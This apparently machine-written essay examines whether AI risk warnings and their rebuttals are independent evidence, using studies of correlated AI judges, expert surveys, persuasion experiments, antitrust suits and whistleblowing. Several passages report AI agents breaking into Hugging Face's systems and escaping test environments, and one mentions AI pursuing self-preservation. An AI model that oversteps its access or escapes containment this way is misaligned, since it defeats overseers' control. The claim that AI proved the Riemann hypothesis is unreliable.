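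*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another, counting the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth only 2.18 independent votes, and adding more similar models could not have raised that above about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Cleverer ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

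Newer models have since replaced several of these judges, including GPT-4o, so the figures may have changed. But the result matters for AI warnings because two organisations that grade their safety tests with AI judges may make many of the same errors, even if they never speak to each other.

Unanimity is especially misleading when advisers' errors are correlated. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If they were independent, all 14 would be wrong about once in 20 million questions. With a correlation of 0.2 in the hidden factors behind their answers, this happens about once in 2,000 questions, and with a correlation of 0.5, about once in 66.

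### How errors become shared

**Common benchmarks and training.** *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 AI judges and found a correlation of 0.53 between the errors of judges from the same model family and 0.34 between those from different families. The 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. *RoPoLL* (2026) compared the scores of 13 judges on three benchmarks. Their average correlation was 0.49 on the two benchmarks with human reference labels and 0.71 on the one that OpenAI's GPT-4 labelled, which *RoPoLL* attributes to the judges' similar training. Similarly, human testers who all use one public benchmark for dangerous abilities will miss whatever its designers left out.

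Experts may also repeat one another's views to protect their reputations. In 1990 David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein modelled managers who make investments in turn and want to look able. Able managers tend to see the same good evidence, while less able ones see only noise, so agreeing with a colleague is a sign of ability. The second manager may therefore copy the first against her own evidence, and if both are wrong, they share the blame.

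Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen showed in 2006 that forecasters who want to seem well informed will lean towards what their audience already believes, if the audience takes their forecasts at face value. Suppose ten testers each privately run a test on a model, each test is right 70% of the time, and the public initially puts the chance of danger at 20%. An alarming result raises a tester's own estimate only to 37%. If the testers have to call the model dangerous or safe and want to be proved right, all ten will call it safe whatever their tests show. But if the model is dangerous, about seven of the ten tests will show it. Anyone who saw those results would put the chance of danger at 88%, but the public hears only that all ten testers called the model safe.

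With a prior of 0.8, the same testers would unanimously announce danger, so this kind of herding can produce alarm as easily as reassurance. But Ottaviani and Sørensen found that when only the best forecaster wins a prize, forecasters exaggerate their differences instead of herding. Commentators who compete for attention may do the same.

**Opinion leaders.** *Bridging Dependence* (2026) reviews models in which each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise votes on her own judgment. Robert Goodin and Kai Spiekermann found a threshold of copying above which a large group's majority vote stops being reliable. If voters who judge for themselves are right 70% of the time, the majority in a very large group is almost always right as long as fewer than 29% copy the leader. Once more than 29% copy, the majority is wrong whenever the leader is, because too few independent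 voters remain to outvote the followers.

Jacob Coxon's resignation post may have had some of this effect. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), it prompted a series of people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI to raise the alarm too. Their warnings added evidence about what insiders believe if they already held those views, but little if the post had changed their minds.

**Staff and funders.** Coxon's account of OpenAI and Anthropic reflects one person's judgment of both companies. Employees who move between organisations take their methods and assumptions with them. A funder can also connect organisations that look separate by choosing which questions they study. For instance, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* presents the views of 111 national security experts on AI's risks. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns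 for limits on advanced AI, supported the project. The experts may be right, but a policymaker who hears from both institutes is hearing from connected sources.

### Counting one source several times

Correlated errors would do less harm if audiences allowed for them, but Enke and Zimmermann (2019) found in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* that many people don't.

Participants in one experiment estimated an unknown number from the signals of four computers, each of which was right on average. One group saw the four signals separately. The other saw the first computer's signal and three reports, each of which averaged that signal with one of the other three signals. The second group could work out all four signals with simple arithmetic, so both groups had the same information.

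Suppose the first computer's signal is 30 and the others are all 10. The best estimate is their average, 15. But a participant who sees 30, 20, 20 and 20 and averages them will say 22.5, because the first signal is part of every report. Enke and Zimmermann scored each participant from 0, for fully correcting for the overlap, to 1, for ignoring it. The median score was 0.68 in the group with overlapping reports and 0.05 in the group without them, with 47 people in each. In the example, a score of 0.68 means an estimate of about 20.

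Higher pay lowered the median only slightly, to 0.65, while a simpler version of the task lowered it to zero. People can evidently correct for repetition when they can see it, so a journalist who points out that five alarming reports all rest on one experiment may do more good than one who finds a sixth report. But individuals varied a good deal, and the participants knew exactly how the reports overlapped, which newspaper readers usually don't.

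A sender has far more power over an audience that makes this error than over a rational one. Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022), in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, consider a receiver who understands how reliable each signal is but treats the signals as independent. A sender with an unlimited number of signals can make her believe anything.

A rational policymaker with a prior of 0.2 would act at most 40% of the time on a test from a single alarm-leaning sender. Suppose the sender runs a very weak test, which flags every dangerous model and 95% of the safe ones. One alarm raises her belief only to about 0.21. The sender then passes the result to 28 organisations, and each publishes it as its own finding. She mistakes these for 28 separate tests, so her belief rises to 0.51 and she acts. The sender can make her act 96% of the time this way. A reassurance-leaning sender could do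 the same with a nearly worthless all-clear.

Hearing from both sides may not help her. In *Polarized extremes and the confused centre*, the same three economists study rival campaigns aimed at such voters and find that competition drives those with extreme views further apart.

### What AI researchers say in surveys

The claim that experts agree about AI's dangers rests largely on surveys. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, regularly surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences, and 2,778 of them responded in 2023. According to Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, depending on the question. The group's 2024 survey had 1,580 respondents. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, reports that over half of them gave at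 least a 10% chance to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and that 72% wanted AI safety research to get higher priority.

In the same year, a University College London survey of 4,260 AI researchers gave a very different impression. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, and only 9% thought the opposite. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about what worried them most.

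The two surveys are compatible. A researcher can put the chance of human extinction at 10%, worry more about disinformation today, and still expect AI to do more good than harm. But everyone who takes a survey gets the same questions, so a badly worded one can push thousands of answers in the same direction. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the 2023 survey for this reason. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the survey's questions were written from the perspective of people who already feared extinction.

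AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the 2023 survey asked about extinction or something similar in four different ways. Three of the questions produced a median of 5% and the fourth 10%. It also defends the sample by noting that about 15% of the people invited responded, compared with 4% for the London survey. The first reply is fairly persuasive on extinction, but wording has made a large difference on other subjects. Respondents in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but when Grace and colleagues asked about the full automation of every occupation, the corresponding year was 2116.

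The choice of respondents can matter even more than the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked a similar question of people attending an event on the subject at Harvard. Their median answer before the event was around 50%, ten times the researchers' 5%, though the wording differed slightly and the surveys were more than two years apart.

Later surveys also show concern:

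- In the 2025 Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).
- MIT Sloan describes a study in which 272 experts judged the catastrophic risks from AI to be far above the levels that society normally tolerates. This was a Delphi study, a method in which participants see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. They may learn from one another, but their final answers are no longer independent.
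- Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI.

### Why experts disagree

Experts also disagree widely, which at least shows that they are not all repeating one view. In the 2025 panel, a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous math problems, by 2040. Another quarter gave it 30% or less. AI solved one in November 2026 by proving the Riemann hypothesis.

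Some disagreements come from different assumptions about how AI will develop. In 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations asked 350 experts how many actors would be able to build frontier AI in 2035. Forty-six per cent said only a few and 54% said dozens, with hardly anyone in between. The council thinks one group expects progress to keep depending on more and more computing power, which few can afford, while the other expects breakthroughs that make powerful models cheap. If so, the experts in each group will be right or wrong together, and their 350 answers to this question may be little more informative than two independent ones.

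Unfamiliarity may be another cause. Many AI researchers have never heard of *instrumental convergence*, the prediction that advanced AI systems with quite different aims would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Researchers who know least about such ideas also tend to worry least, perhaps because they have missed an important argument. But people who already fear AI are more likely to seek out such arguments, so the pattern doesn't show that learning about them would change anyone's mind.

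### Is the alarm independent?

Alexander argues that the warnings can't be a corporate scheme. Most of the researchers in the 2024 survey were academics without a company affiliation. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, both began campaigning in 2023, Hinton after leaving Google. Dario Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

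This is good evidence against a shared commercial interest. It is much weaker evidence against correlated errors, and some of it suggests that the errors are correlated. Amodei's 2013 discussion was with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about superintelligence, and other people concerned about AI safety. By 2017 Amodei was working on safety at OpenAI with Paul Christiano, who later founded a research nonprofit and put the chance of doom at 50% once AI reaches human level. Their sincerity is hard to doubt, but they developed their views partly together. If the arguments they shared contain a mistake, several of the best-known warners may be repeating it.

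The July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. It listed 1,171 signatories at one point, most of them from two companies. If their errors had a correlation of only 0.1, the signatories would provide as much evidence as 9.9 independent sources. With a correlation of 0.5, they would provide as much as two. Nobody has measured the correlation, and nobody can measure it directly for a catastrophe that happens at most once.

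But agreement alone doesn't prove a shared error. People who see the same sound evidence should agree, and the signatories work with systems that outsiders can't inspect. Some of the evidence also doesn't depend on anyone's theories. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems regardless of what Amodei and Christiano believed in 2017. People with a common background also don't always reach the same conclusion. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, says he isn't worried.

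### The same test for the sceptics

LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion, so readers may ask whether self-interest shapes his reassurance, the same question Alexander tries to settle about the warners. Donald Trump and David Sacks both dismissed the autumn's warnings, but Sacks advises Trump, so they hardly count as two independent sources.

Sceptical researchers may share errors too. Those who expect slow progress rely on the same history of AI repeatedly falling short of its promises. The experts who gave AI little chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 were surprised together within about a year. Researchers had also revised their views together before, when the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. These misjudgments show that the cautious view of a whole profession can be a correlated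 error, but they concern what AI can do, and a person could have made them and still be right that it is safe.

The finding that researchers don't worry much about extinction also has a common source. The same London team wrote the open question, and one person did most of the sorting of thousands of answers into categories by hand. Refusals like Dietterich's could skew the AI Impacts surveys the other way by leaving them with too few sceptics.

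When errors within each camp are correlated, the camps' sizes matter much less than they seem to. Suppose 1,171 people warn of danger and 50 say there is none, and errors within each camp have a correlation of 0.1. The larger camp then provides as much information as 9.9 independent sources, and the smaller one as much as 8.5. The value of a new source depends on how its errors relate to those of the sources already consulted. If a policymaker has consulted one expert, a second, equally accurate expert whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's adds a third as much information as the first provided. Someone whose estimates have twice the error variance but whose errors are independent adds half as much. After hearing from several AI researchers, the policymaker might therefore learn more from an insurer or a network security firm that has dealt with AI-driven attacks, even if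 it knows much less about how the models work.

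## The case that the warners act together

Each side of the AI dispute accuses the other of agreeing in private on what to tell the public. This would be more deliberate than a shared error, which people can make without ever speaking to each other. Critics of the alarm say AI companies are staging a panic for profit, while critics of the reassurance say investors and political groups are campaigning against anyone who warns. If either charge is true, the policymaker is hearing from fewer separate senders than she thinks.

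How much collusion harms the policymaker depends on who is colluding. Senders who choose their signals jointly behave like a single sender. This makes little difference among alarm-leaning companies, because they have no reason to correct one another anyway. The policymaker loses most when the colluding senders would otherwise have exposed one another.

### How collusion changes what the public learns

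Gentzkow and Kamenica proved that collusion is never more informative than rivalry under the matching condition, where each sender can supply alone whatever all of them could supply together. Similarly, *Collective Sampling* (2023) finds that senders who gather public evidence bit by bit never gather strictly more when they act jointly than when they compete. But rivals who gather evidence this way may stop earlier than rivals who commit to all their tests at once, so competition may produce less information in this setting.

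Warners can collude without meeting. Suppose two AI developers have tested each other's models and found hazards in both. A developer that exposes its rival gains customers worth 3, and the rival loses 5. If both expose each other, new restrictions leave each of them 2 worse off than if both had kept quiet. If they face this choice only once, both will expose their rival, because a gain of 3 is better than nothing and a loss of 2 is better than a loss of 5. But suppose they face it every quarter, and each stays silent only as long as the other does. A developer that breaks the silence then gains 3 once and loses 2 in every later quarter. Staying silent is better for both if each values the next quarter's results at 60% or more of this quarter's. The public then learns nothing about the hazards from either company, though each could have disclosed them.

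Where the matching condition fails, joint action can inform the public. The two drug companies that each stayed silent about their own product would have published both tests if they had merged, so an antitrust authority that blocked the merger would have left patients knowing less. If the companies stay separate but face the same choice repeatedly, and each publishes only as long as the other does, both will keep publishing provided they value the next period at least 40% as much as the present one.

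AI companies could gain in a similar way from reporting incidents together. Suppose a hidden flaw would make each company's agents break out of their test environments twice a year on average, rather than once. A policymaker who thinks there is a 20% chance that the flaw exists would raise her estimate to only 27% if she learned of two break-outs at one company in a year, but to 63% if she learned of ten across five companies. A company that published its two incidents alone might lose customers who thought its agents were unusually prone to breaking out. A joint report could give the total without naming any company, and if the flaw affects every company equally, the policymaker would learn as much from the total as from the separate figures.

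But the companies would want to publish the total only if they gained from it as a group. If ten break-outs would lead to restrictions on all five, companies that controlled the pool would keep the total secret, and more reliably than five rivals would. So it matters who decides what to release. California's 2025 frontier AI law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and requires the office, not the companies, to publish anonymised yearly summaries from 2027.

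### The charge that the alarm serves the companies

Alexander distinguishes three motives that cynics attribute to the companies: advertising their products, distracting the public from present harms, and securing rules that shut out competitors.

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, the media scholar Michael Serazio (2026) argues that warnings about AI danger also work as advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing share listings that might value them at a trillion dollars, and investors at that price expect an extraordinarily powerful product. Serazio reasons that an AI that can wipe out civilisation can surely handle some work emails. He doesn't accuse anyone of lying, and he thinks the risks can be real and the advertising "intentional or not".

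In September, Sarah Shoker charged that the warnings distract from other subjects. ABC News lists some that are less comfortable for Silicon Valley than extinction, including the environmental effects of data centres, mass surveillance and the use of AI in war.

The last charge is *regulatory capture*, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. David Sacks has repeatedly accused Anthropic of this, saying it uses fear to obtain strict rules that only it can easily comply with, which would eliminate start-ups and open models. He called the regulator he expects "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers, and predicted long queues of models waiting for approval while China moved ahead. Sacks wrote that Dario Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, whereas Sacks and his allies think it is "too powerful to centralize". Kahn reports the exchange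 in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (2026). Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) makes a similar libertarian argument, blaming the fear of superintelligence for decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer hands.

Ahmadzai (2026) makes a left-wing version of this argument in *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?*, claiming that corporations are orchestrating a panic to invite regulation that protects existing power instead of the public. He also objects to talk of AI "going rogue" because it shifts blame from companies to machines. He argues that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI should have explained its own failures, such as flawed protocols and excessive ambition, but the industry instead told a story about a cunning model.

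Sacks fears rules that are too strict for small companies, while Ahmadzai fears rules that are too lenient on large ones. Both could be right about the same law if it required expensive paperwork but left the largest developers free to do what they were already doing.

The warners could act together without conspiring. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how laws against selling alcohol on Sundays won support from two groups that did not need to talk to each other. Baptists wanted the laws for moral reasons, which gave the laws a respectable justification, and bootleggers wanted them because they shut down legal competitors once a week. In the AI dispute, worried researchers would be the Baptists and the leading companies the bootleggers, though Amodei could be both.

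### Which replies meet which charge

Alexander answers all three charges the same way. He argues that experts outside the companies are as worried as those inside, that the companies' leaders were worried long before they had companies, and that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb".

The first two arguments work well against anyone who thinks the companies invented the danger to sell chatbots, but Serazio never says that they did. Evidence that the warnings drive buyers away would be a better reply to him, and there is a little of it. In August the investor Gavin Baker complained that Amodei was fuelling public hostility to AI and making business harder for the whole industry. An admission that a company's agents broke out of a test without anyone noticing also seems unlikely to win over a bank, which presumably wants a system that is both powerful and under control.

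These costs also support Alexander's claim that a plot would be dumb, but mainly for the industry as a whole. A single company could still profit if frightened customers moved to the developer that seemed most careful.

His arguments don't answer the distraction charge, because a sincere warning takes up as much space in the news as an insincere one. To settle it, someone would have to show whether coverage of surveillance or military AI fell as coverage of extinction rose. In September, more of Quinnipiac's respondents worried about people misusing AI than about AI agents acting on their own, so the public had at least not forgotten the danger of human misuse.

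The age of Amodei's proposal counts against the charge of capture. In 2017, when he worked at OpenAI, he told an interviewer that he feared an arms race between AI developers and hoped to make them cooperate. He hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI labs that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman couldn't see how this would help the company beat its competitors, and kept asking how to raise more money. Brockman's reaction is evidence that the proposal wasn't a scheme to make OpenAI rich. The early date also shows that Amodei didn't adopt the idea for Anthropic's benefit, but the proposal may be worth much more to him now that he runs Anthropic, which has annual revenue of about $65 billion.

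Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to propose regulation that slows down the leading companies and helps smaller ones. He says many of the rules it has favoured exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most capable models. This directly answers Sacks's claim about start-ups, and anyone can check it against the text of a law. California's law, which Anthropic endorsed, puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

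An exemption protects a start-up only while it stays small. Suppose compliance costs any covered developer $20 million a year. That is 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue but 4% of the revenue of a company that has just passed the $500 million threshold. A competitor would therefore take on the burden just as it becomes a serious threat. Kahn accepts that large companies probably find compliance easier but doesn't think this is decisive. He points out that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though it regulates them more heavily than the federal government regulates AI developers. But opening a restaurant doesn't take billions of dollars' worth of chips, so the comparison may understate how hard it is for AI start-ups to compete. Amodei himself says that AI tends to concentrate economic power because of the computing it needs.

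Exemptions do not answer Ahmadzai's complaint that the rules would spare the large companies. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident is more relevant. The company paused parts of its training for two weeks, tightened the environments in which it tests models and added monitoring of the models' reasoning. A company that blamed only the machine would have had no reason to change its own procedures. But OpenAI chose these measures itself, and Ahmadzai wants it to answer to someone else. A clearer test would be whether the companies support laws that make them pay for damage their agents do.

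Showing that the warners are sincere does not refute the Baptists and bootleggers argument, since Yandle's Baptists were sincere too. The way to test the argument is to ask who a proposed rule would burden and who it would spare, and the answer may differ from one proposal to the next.

Some critics accuse the warners of correlated error rather than bad faith. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, says that the warnings aren't just marketing hype and that the people issuing them believe what they say. But he doesn't think their belief is a reason for anyone else to share it, because practically the whole AI safety community also belongs to the Rationalists, a movement with strong views about superintelligence.

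### The charge that the reassurance is organised

Critics of the warners have also been accused of running a coordinated campaign. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, studied posts on X attacking people who warn about AI. Using AI tools and keyword searches, he collected over 10,000 posts, identified dozens of accounts promoting the attacks, and sorted their arguments into nine types. Some posters called effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety work, a "doomer cult". Others tied AI safety to the "woke left", criticised the evaluator METR, or argued that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. Versions of these arguments had long existed, but each spiked immediately after Jacob Coxon's resignation.

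Many of the accounts belonged to an overlapping network with ties to the White House, the AI industry and its political operatives. Johnston names the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the podcast *All-In*, and the advocacy groups Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future. He also found that people with no known ties to the industry posted heavily, including some on the left who dismiss safety fears as industry hype.

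The study is good evidence that people with money at stake did much of the posting, but weaker evidence that they planned it together. Johnston searched for posts that fitted the attacks and then looked at who had written them, so he was bound to find accounts that sounded alike. Independent critics would also produce a sudden spike if they all read the same viral post on the same evening. A comparison with accounts that support AI safety would have helped, because posting by those accounts probably spiked too. It would be stronger evidence of planning if several accounts had used identical wording before it appeared anywhere else in public.

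Johnston also has a stake, because he belongs to the movement under attack. He founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for AI companies to keep their safety promises. He concedes that many well-funded groups are trying to spread their message about AI risk, and he concludes that the accusation of a paid campaign fits the accusers as much as it fits their targets.

Political spending is easier to document than coordination. Leading the Future, which opposes strict regulation, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its founding backers include Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The *New York Times* reported the same month that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections. These are amounts raised or committed as of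 early in the election year, not final totals.

The donations don't fit a single plot by the AI industry, either for or against regulation. Brockman helped fund the opponents of regulation, while Anthropic funded its supporters and the head of Brockman's company later called for a slower pace. These donors are real opponents, but voters may not learn much from their rivalry. Most political advertising is cheap talk, and spending $100 million to repeat a claim doesn't make it easier to check.

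### The lawsuit over the slowdown

On 18 September four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the four companies agreed to improve their models more slowly. Their only claim is under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements between competitors. They want an injunction and triple damages, and they hope to represent all the companies' paying subscribers in the United States.

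The plaintiffs describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's essay of 12 September as the offer and the same-day replies from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis as the acceptance. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They also point to a working group of company representatives that they say had met regularly since July. On 15 September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

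Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. The plaintiffs treat the request as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead as proof of intent. This discourages developers from openly asking whether they may discuss safety with rivals, because asking creates evidence against them.

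Harm will be harder to prove, because antitrust plaintiffs usually point to a price that has risen, and these subscribers were paying the same as before. They argue that they paid for continuing improvements and will now get fewer of them. They concede that the effect hasn't yet reached any product, since the alleged agreement was only days old when they sued (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*).

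By 3 October the plaintiffs had served all four companies, and none had responded. Responses were due in mid-October, and the court scheduled the first case conference for 23 December. No judge had ruled on whether an agreement existed.

The companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad legal exemption that would let them slow down together. In October the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

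### Slowing down together and speaking together

The lawsuit concerns an agreement about what companies do, which is separate from the charge that the warners agree on what to say. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The plaintiffs don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, even warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-making companies control its safety.

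Companies could slow down together while each reported honestly on its own models, or race as fast as possible while agreeing to hide their worst incidents. American law also treats the two differently. Courts generally allow competitors to lobby the government together, and the plaintiffs say they do not object to the companies seeking regulation or an exemption.

The companies' employees signed the July statement together and openly, so the audience could count it as one message. A secret script would do more harm, but it would be hard to hide among so many people. If each of the 1,171 signatories had a 0.1% chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance of it staying secret that year would be only 31%. With ten executives, it would be 99%. A secret script is therefore much more plausible among a few executives than across their whole staff, and no public evidence shows that one existed.

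An agreement to slow down could still limit what the public learns. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of conspiring to delay devices that reduce pollution, and the carmakers settled without a trial. If no carmaker develops such a device, nobody can show a regulator that it works. Likewise, if no developer trains a more powerful model, nobody finds out whether that model would have been dangerous, so predictions of danger and predictions of safety both go untested.

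But a slowdown also needs monitoring, because each company would want proof that the others had slowed down. Each would also have a reason to expose a cheat. An agreement with outside inspectors could therefore produce evidence that ordinary competition does not, as long as the inspectors are allowed to publish it. If they report only to the companies, the agreement would make it easy for the companies to keep one another's secrets.

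### Silence and resignation

A company can suppress a warning without colluding with its rivals by paying its own staff to stay silent. Companies often ask departing employees to sign a *non-disparagement agreement*, which is a promise not to criticise the employer. These agreements turn thousands of people who might each have reported a hazard into a single sender, while leaving them free to praise the company. If the agreements are confidential, an outsider can't tell whether former staff are silent because they saw nothing alarming or because they signed one.

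OpenAI used such terms until May 2024, when it dropped them after a report by the news site Vox. It had threatened that anyone who refused to sign might lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left that year, refused although it could have cost him $2 million, by Alexander's account. Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares when he left Anthropic.

Economists call an action of this kind a costly signal, because it distinguishes people who mean what they say from people who merely find it useful to say it. The policymaker in the earlier example has a prior of 20%. Suppose insiders become convinced of danger in 60% of the cases where models are dangerous and in 20% of the cases where they are safe. A company issues an alarming press release whenever its insiders are convinced, and half the time when they aren't, because the publicity attracts investors. The press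 release raises the policymaker's estimate of danger only to 25%. If an insider gives up a fortune to issue the same warning, which nobody would do without being convinced, the policymaker's estimate rises to 43%.

This is a large difference, but it still leaves her below the 50% at which she acts. Giving up a fortune proves only that the insider believes the warning. The sum also overstates the insider's sacrifice if leaving brings fame or a better job.

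The calculation also assumes that she was watching that particular insider from the start. In a large company, somebody may resign in alarm even if the models are safe. Suppose that each of 1,000 employees has a 0.3% chance of doing so if the models are dangerous and a 0.1% chance if they are safe. Learning that at least one has resigned then raises her estimate only to 27%, while learning that three or more have resigned raises it to 64%. These figures hold only if the employees decide independently.

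Whistleblower laws make it less risky to speak. California's law forbids large AI developers from punishing staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to people inside the company with the power to investigate. It doesn't protect them for posting the same warning on X. Lowering the risk should bring more warnings, but each one is weaker evidence of how strongly the sender believes it. That loss is acceptable if the reports contain documents or test logs, because an official who can check the evidence has less need to know what the whistleblower sacrificed.

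Even people who agree about the danger disagree about whether worried employees should leave. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, criticises the view that such employees are obliged to quit and raise awareness. He wants a global pause and, as a backup, wants the safety-minded companies to pause together for as long as their lead over the others lasts and spend that time on alignment research. The backup plan requires good alignment teams inside those companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replies that quitting a major lab while raising the alarm obviously works.

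Coxon's post reached a huge audience. But an employee can give up the job as a warning only once, and afterwards knows less and less about what the company is building. If everyone who is worried leaves, the public gets many credible warnings at once and then loses the people most likely to notice and report the next incident.

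## Whether competition has reduced bias in experiments and other markets

Economists have tested these arguments in laboratories, where the experimenter knows the truth, and in markets where the truth sometimes comes out later. In the laboratory, adding a rival sender left the audience better informed when senders couldn't falsify their evidence, but often made little difference when they could lie. In markets, competition made stock analysts less biased but may have made credit ratings worse.

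### Rivals who choose their tests

*Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment* (Wu and Ye, 2021) came closest to testing the claim that competition between opposed senders reveals the truth. A computer drew a ball from a box of three red and seven blue balls, and a receiver earned money for guessing its colour correctly. In one version, 92 students at the University of Arizona played in pairs. The sender earned money only if the receiver guessed red, and could choose a perfect detector, a noisy one or none. The noisy detector recognised every red ball but also called a fifth of the blue ones red, much like the padded alarm of a lone warner who leans toward alarm. In the other version, 105 students played in threes. A second sender, who earned money if the receiver guessed blue, saw the first detector and its result and could then add another detector.

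In theory, a lone sender should choose the noisy detector, which signals red 44% of the time although only 30% of the balls are red. If there is a rival, the first sender should switch to the perfect detector. The rival can answer a noisy red signal with a noisy blue one, and the receiver should then guess blue because most of the balls are blue. The first sender would win only 24% of the time with the noisy detector, compared with 30% with the perfect one.

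Lone senders chose the noisy detector two thirds of the time. First senders who faced a rival chose it 18 percentage points less often, but still more often than any other detector. A receiver who made the best use of the signals would have been right 87.9% of the time with one sender and 95.6% with two. Real receivers were right 86% and 93% of the time. Rivalry removed almost two thirds of the uncertainty that a lone sender left, but it didn't produce the full revelation that the theory predicts.

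About 73% of the extra information came from the second sender's own detector, and 27% from better choices by the first sender. Second senders answered a noisy red signal in the most profitable way only 56% of the time, and receivers also made mistakes. As a result, first senders earned about as much from the noisy detector as from the perfect one. If AI developers respond similarly, an outside critic who can test their models will inform the public mainly through the results of those tests, and only slightly by pushing developers to choose better tests. But a developer that faces the same critics for years may learn to fear their replies more than the students did in 30 rounds.

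Wu and Ye's two senders could both examine the same ball, whereas in 2000 Michael Block and three colleagues varied what each side knew in a mock civil dispute. They compared an adversarial procedure, in which the parties question each other, with an inquisitorial one, in which a neutral judge asks the questions. When only one party knew about a damaging fact, it came out more often under the inquisitorial procedure. When the opponent had a clue to it, the adversarial procedure did better. This fits the theory's emphasis on the matching condition, because opponents can do little to expose evidence they know nothing about.

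### Rivals who can lie

*Welfare and competition in expert advice markets* (Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari, 2024) reports an experiment with 192 students at the University of Trento. A computer drew a number between −100 and 100, usually close to zero, and showed it to two senders, who could misreport it to a decision-maker. She then had to guess whether the number was positive or negative. One sender always wanted her to guess positive and the other always wanted her to guess negative. A sender earned 800 points if she guessed the way that sender wanted, and lost about eight points for each unit of exaggeration.

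Decision-makers were right 72.2% of the time when only one sender could report and 74.0% of the time when both could, and their earnings didn't differ significantly. The average amount that senders spent on lying in each round rose from 86 points to 182. The second sender mostly added another distorted report, whereas the one in Wu and Ye's experiment could run an honest test and helped receivers.

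The average accuracy combines two very different results. Decision-makers were right 95% of the time when the two reports agreed on the sign, but 49% of the time, about the same as chance, when the reports conflicted.

*Nothing But the Truth?* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008) had found a similar pattern with 324 students, who answered multiple-choice maths problems for 50 cents each. Before each problem, two students saw the right answer and acted as experts. One earned money for every listener who answered correctly, and the other for every listener who answered wrongly. Listeners knew the experts were opponents but not which was which. In theory they should have ignored both, but they seem to have trusted the experts whenever the two agreed. This worked well because both experts lied about the same problem only twice.

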